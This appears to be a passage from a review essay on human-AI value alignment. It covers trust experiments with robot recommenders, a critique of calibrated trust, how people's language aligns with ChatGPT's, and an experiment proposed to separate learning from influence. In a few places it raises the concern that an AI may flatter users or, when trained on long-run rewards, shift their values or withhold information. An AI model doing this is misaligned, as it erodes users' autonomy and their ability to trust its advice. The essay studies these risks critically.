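Most of this research assumes that a team benefits when the robot shares the person's values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested this assumption with 54 students. Each student guided a simulated soldier through a town, searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone estimated the danger and a recommender system advised whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it meant losing 5 points of health. Students differed in how they weighed health against time.

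The recommender learned a student's weights from her choices, using a model in which trust affects whether she follows advice:

P(follow) = t + (1 - t) × q

Here t is her trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that she would have chosen the recommended action anyway, which comes from the choice model. Suppose the recommender advises sending the armoured robot, which is the cautious action. Without advice, a cautious student would have sent it 80% of the time and a hurried one 30%. If both have a trust of 0.6, they follow the advice with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.72. At a trust of 0.9, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.93, so following the advice barely distinguishes them. Agreement therefore reveals less about people's values when they trust the system more.

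Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the recommender. One version assumed that the student shared its fixed weights. Another learned the student's weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but based its advice on its own weights. The third, adaptive version learned her weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the two versions that learned started from a guess based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24, they started by treating all weights as equally likely.

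| Average result | Fixed weights | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adopts the student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed guess** | | | |
| Trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No informed guess** | | | |
| Trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

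With no informed guess, students trusted the adaptive version much more than the fixed one and reported a lower workload. With a good guess, adapting brought no benefit, and students said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive version. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it harder to predict. A good model of the average student was therefore enough, much as the pooled model in PRISM-X did almost as well as the personalised one. However, the students were fairly similar, and an average would probably work less well for a more varied population.

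The differences in team performance were not statistically significant in either experiment. Performance may still have changed, because individual scores varied widely and a sample of 24 could easily miss a six-point difference.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports on the same 24 students and suggests why their trust rose without a clear gain in performance. The students had enough information to decide for themselves, and the adaptive version recommended what they would have done anyway. If so, they trusted it because it agreed with them, which is worryingly similar to why people rate flattering chatbots highly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of the card game Hanabi with 241 participants, also found that people don't always prefer the AI teammates they do best with.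 Other measures, such as how varied the AI's actions were, predicted participants' preferences better than the team's final score did.

Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations, in which conflicting values lowered trust in the robot only when the danger was high. When a very cautious simulated person worked with an equally cautious robot, trust was generally low although their values matched. The robot's advice was sensible given the odds, but the person judged it by what happened, and at most sites in a quiet town the precaution wasted time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that it may not always be best for a robot to fully adopt a person's values. This conclusion depends on their assumption that people judge advice by its immediate outcome.

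### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

If people can trust a robot because it agrees with them, simply raising trust is a poor goal. Many researchers aim instead for calibrated trust, where people trust and rely on a system as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this goal is still too narrow because it reduces the person's role to accepting or rejecting what the system proposes.

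They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An app recommends the left path because it is shorter. The app is right about the distance, so her trust in it is justified. But the path has no shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, but these options never came up in her exchange with the app.

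Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which AI could help with a decision: choosing between the options, choosing a way to decide, and working out the goals and options in the first place. Trust calibration concerns only whether to delegate the choice to the machine. It suits what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list all the options and outcomes. In a large world, people cannot list them all, and there may be no correct answer to use in measuring how trustworthy the system is. The system may also change what its user wants, and therefore the standard she uses to judge its advice.

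The case for calibration is stronger than this example suggests. Large decisions contain smaller factual questions, such as how long a path is or how soon the storm will arrive, and the hiker needs to know how far to trust the app on each. Her mistake was arguably to treat a reliable answer about distance as an answer about safety, which is a broader kind of calibration failure than most experiments measure. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also calls for research to look beyond single responses, but still lists calibrated reliance among the research's aims. Knowing when to check is a large part of working well with an assistant for the programmer in its example, who checks the assistant's code more carefully after it makes mistakes and less carefully once it proves reliable again.

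Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters and that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, but they object to using calibration as a general standard. A more formal version compares people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker, but they argue that this works only after someone has settled what the person wants. Their alternative, in which people and AI jointly work out what is uncertain, is harder to evaluate. They concede that few people would call the hiker's decision a success after her injury, however sound her reasoning. They report no experiment in which their approach led to better decisions.

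The criticism applies most clearly to experiments that measure trust by counting how often people follow advice. Bhat and Shi's students could accept or reject a recommendation, but they could not ask the drone to scan a site again or skip a dangerous building. In the scout game, explanations improved people's understanding without significantly changing their trust, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the improvement.

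### Adapting in conversation

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's words and style. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) examined whether the same happens with chatbots, using 15,881 conversations between a person and ChatGPT and 10,784 between two people. They scored each pair of successive messages from 0 to 1 for similarity in vocabulary, function words such as "the" and "of", politeness markers, and emotional tone, then averaged the four scores to measure alignment.

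Alignment fell early in conversations between people and in conversations with ChatGPT, then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT. When a person hedged, apologised or otherwise softened a message to another person, the reply tended to be more similar to that message, whereas users' replies tended to be less similar when ChatGPT softened its messages. Moral language about purity was associated with less alignment between people, but with more when ChatGPT used it. Giving the other party room to shape the conversation was associated with more alignment in both settings.

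The reversal for softening is statistically significant but very small. The published coefficients imply that three more softening markers per hundred words would lower an alignment score of 0.5 to about 0.496 after a ChatGPT message and raise it to about 0.502 after a human one. There are also other differences between the two collections. The human pairs were equals who chatted about articles supplied to them, while ChatGPT's users mostly wanted something from it and received far longer messages than they wrote. Mitiaeva and Xiao compared speakers within each collection and checked that message length and changes of topic did not reverse their results, but they acknowledge that differences between the collections may still matter. All the AI conversations were with GPT models, the newest of them GPT-4.1 Mini.

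Even a large effect would be weak evidence about values. Suppose a user asks, "Should I take the job?" The question and the answer "You should take the job" contain six different words and share four of them, which gives a vocabulary score of 0.67. "You should not take the job" gives the opposite advice but still scores 0.57, while "Definitely" agrees with the first answer and scores zero. A user may repeat a chatbot's moral terms because she now accepts them, because she is arguing against them, or because she needs them to ask her next question. Mitiaeva and Xiao note that their measure cannot distinguish voluntary adaptation from matching imposed by the structure of the exchange. It can show that a person and a chatbot respond to each other differently from two people, but not whether anyone's values changed.

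### A moving target

Suppose a student gives health a weight of 0.8 and her robot gives it 0.4. After a month together, both give it 0.5. If alignment is measured only by the gap between their weights, this counts as a success. But the student's weight changed by 0.3 and the robot's by 0.1. She may have learned that injuries are less serious than she feared, or she may have grown used to the robot's advice.

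The same problem can affect measures of performance. Bhat and Shi scored each mission by the health and time remaining, weighted by the preferences the student had stated just before it. This is a sensible way to respect individual goals, but if a robot had persuaded students during one mission to care more about speed, a fast next mission in which they lost a lot of health would have scored higher than it would have under their original preferences.

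McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. They found concerns in the literature that agents may change people's values in ways nobody can foresee, and that long interaction with machines could harm people's morals, which is called moral deskilling. They also warn that a misaligned system might reinforce outdated values. Holding people's values fixed would therefore not solve the problem, because people have good reasons to change their minds. The review shows that these worries are common among researchers, but it does not measure how often the changes occur. One person coded the papers, and the search ended in November 2023.

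Chen and colleagues build change into the goal of training. Instead of rewarding single responses, they would reward the whole course of an interaction:

maximise the expected sum of r(x, a_H, a_AI; history)

Here x is the situation at each step, a_H and a_AI are the actions of the person and the AI, and the reward r can depend on everything so far. A coding assistant could then earn reward for admitting uncertainty, which may annoy the programmer at the time but lead to better code. The proposal came from a workshop of 70 researchers, and Chen and colleagues have not yet trained a system this way.

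If the reward r comes from the programmer's ratings along the way, the system can also raise it by changing what she wants. Chen and colleagues recognise that such a system could shape people's beliefs, trust or attention in ways they never endorsed, for instance by withholding information for the sake of long-run results. They argue that this danger is a reason to study the problem rather than avoid it. Their argument supports the research, but it doesn't justify deploying such a system before someone knows how to detect the influence.

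Most PRISM-X participants still agreed with what they had written about AI two years earlier. This is only partly reassuring, because a person can keep endorsing honesty and fairness while a machine gradually changes what she counts as fair.

### Does human adaptation excuse bad systems?

If people learn to work around a system's faults, its developer has less reason to fix them. The London traveller who learns to check the arrival time of every "cheapest" flight has adapted to a defect. The assistant's satisfaction ratings may improve even though the assistant hasn't changed, and a user who arrives too late for a wedding may be blamed for not having learned to use it properly. Calling this alignment makes it sound like progress. Mitiaeva and Xiao found that users contributed more of the language that organises a conversation than ChatGPT did, whereas partners in conversations between people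 contributed about equally. This hints that users do the extra work, though some of the difference is natural because the person who wants something has to explain it.

Proponents can answer that they never meant obedience, since Shen and colleagues' definition includes learning to criticise, audit and refuse AI. People must be able to recognise a fault before they can demand its repair. Chen and colleagues add that studying how people and AI work together complements other alignment work. Even a well-designed assistant will lack some of what its user knows, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that human-AI teams often fail to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone unless someone deliberately structures the collaboration.

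The reply answers the charge that two-way alignment means submission, but it leaves the developer's incentives unchanged. In practice, it matters whether understanding the system gives people any power over it. A nurse may learn that the hospital robot values speed above patients. If she can't get its priorities changed and can only step out of its way, the explanation has made a bad robot easier to tolerate. Developers could guard against this by also testing each new version on people who have not yet learned to work around its faults.

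### Separating learning from influence

To tell whether people have learned from a machine or merely yielded to it, researchers would need to control what the machine values. They could run the town search with two robots, one that gives health a weight of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.5, and assign people to them at random. Participants would write down their own weights beforehand. Afterwards, everyone would see the same record of injuries and delays, so that both groups had the same facts.

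Suppose both groups start with an average weight of 0.7 on health. If both end at 0.75, the cause is something they shared, possibly the facts. If the group with the cautious robot ends at 0.75 and the group with the hasty one at 0.65, each has moved towards its own robot's values. Shared facts cannot explain that difference, although different experiences during the missions might. A third group that saw the record but had no robot would show how much the facts alone change people's weights.

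Researchers would also have to test what participants knew about the robot, using measures like those of Sanneman and Shah. A participant who can correctly state the robot's weights but keeps her own has learned about the robot without adopting its values. If her weights have moved towards the robot's and she cannot say what it values, she was probably influenced without noticing.

The measurements should continue for some weeks without the robot, in case the shift fades. At the end, researchers could tell participants that their robot's values had been assigned at random, show them how their answers had changed, and ask whether they now stood by their earlier or later answers. A participant might still defend a change that the robot caused, and she might be right to, since good advice also influences people. But she would be judging the change knowing that another robot might have moved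 her the other way.
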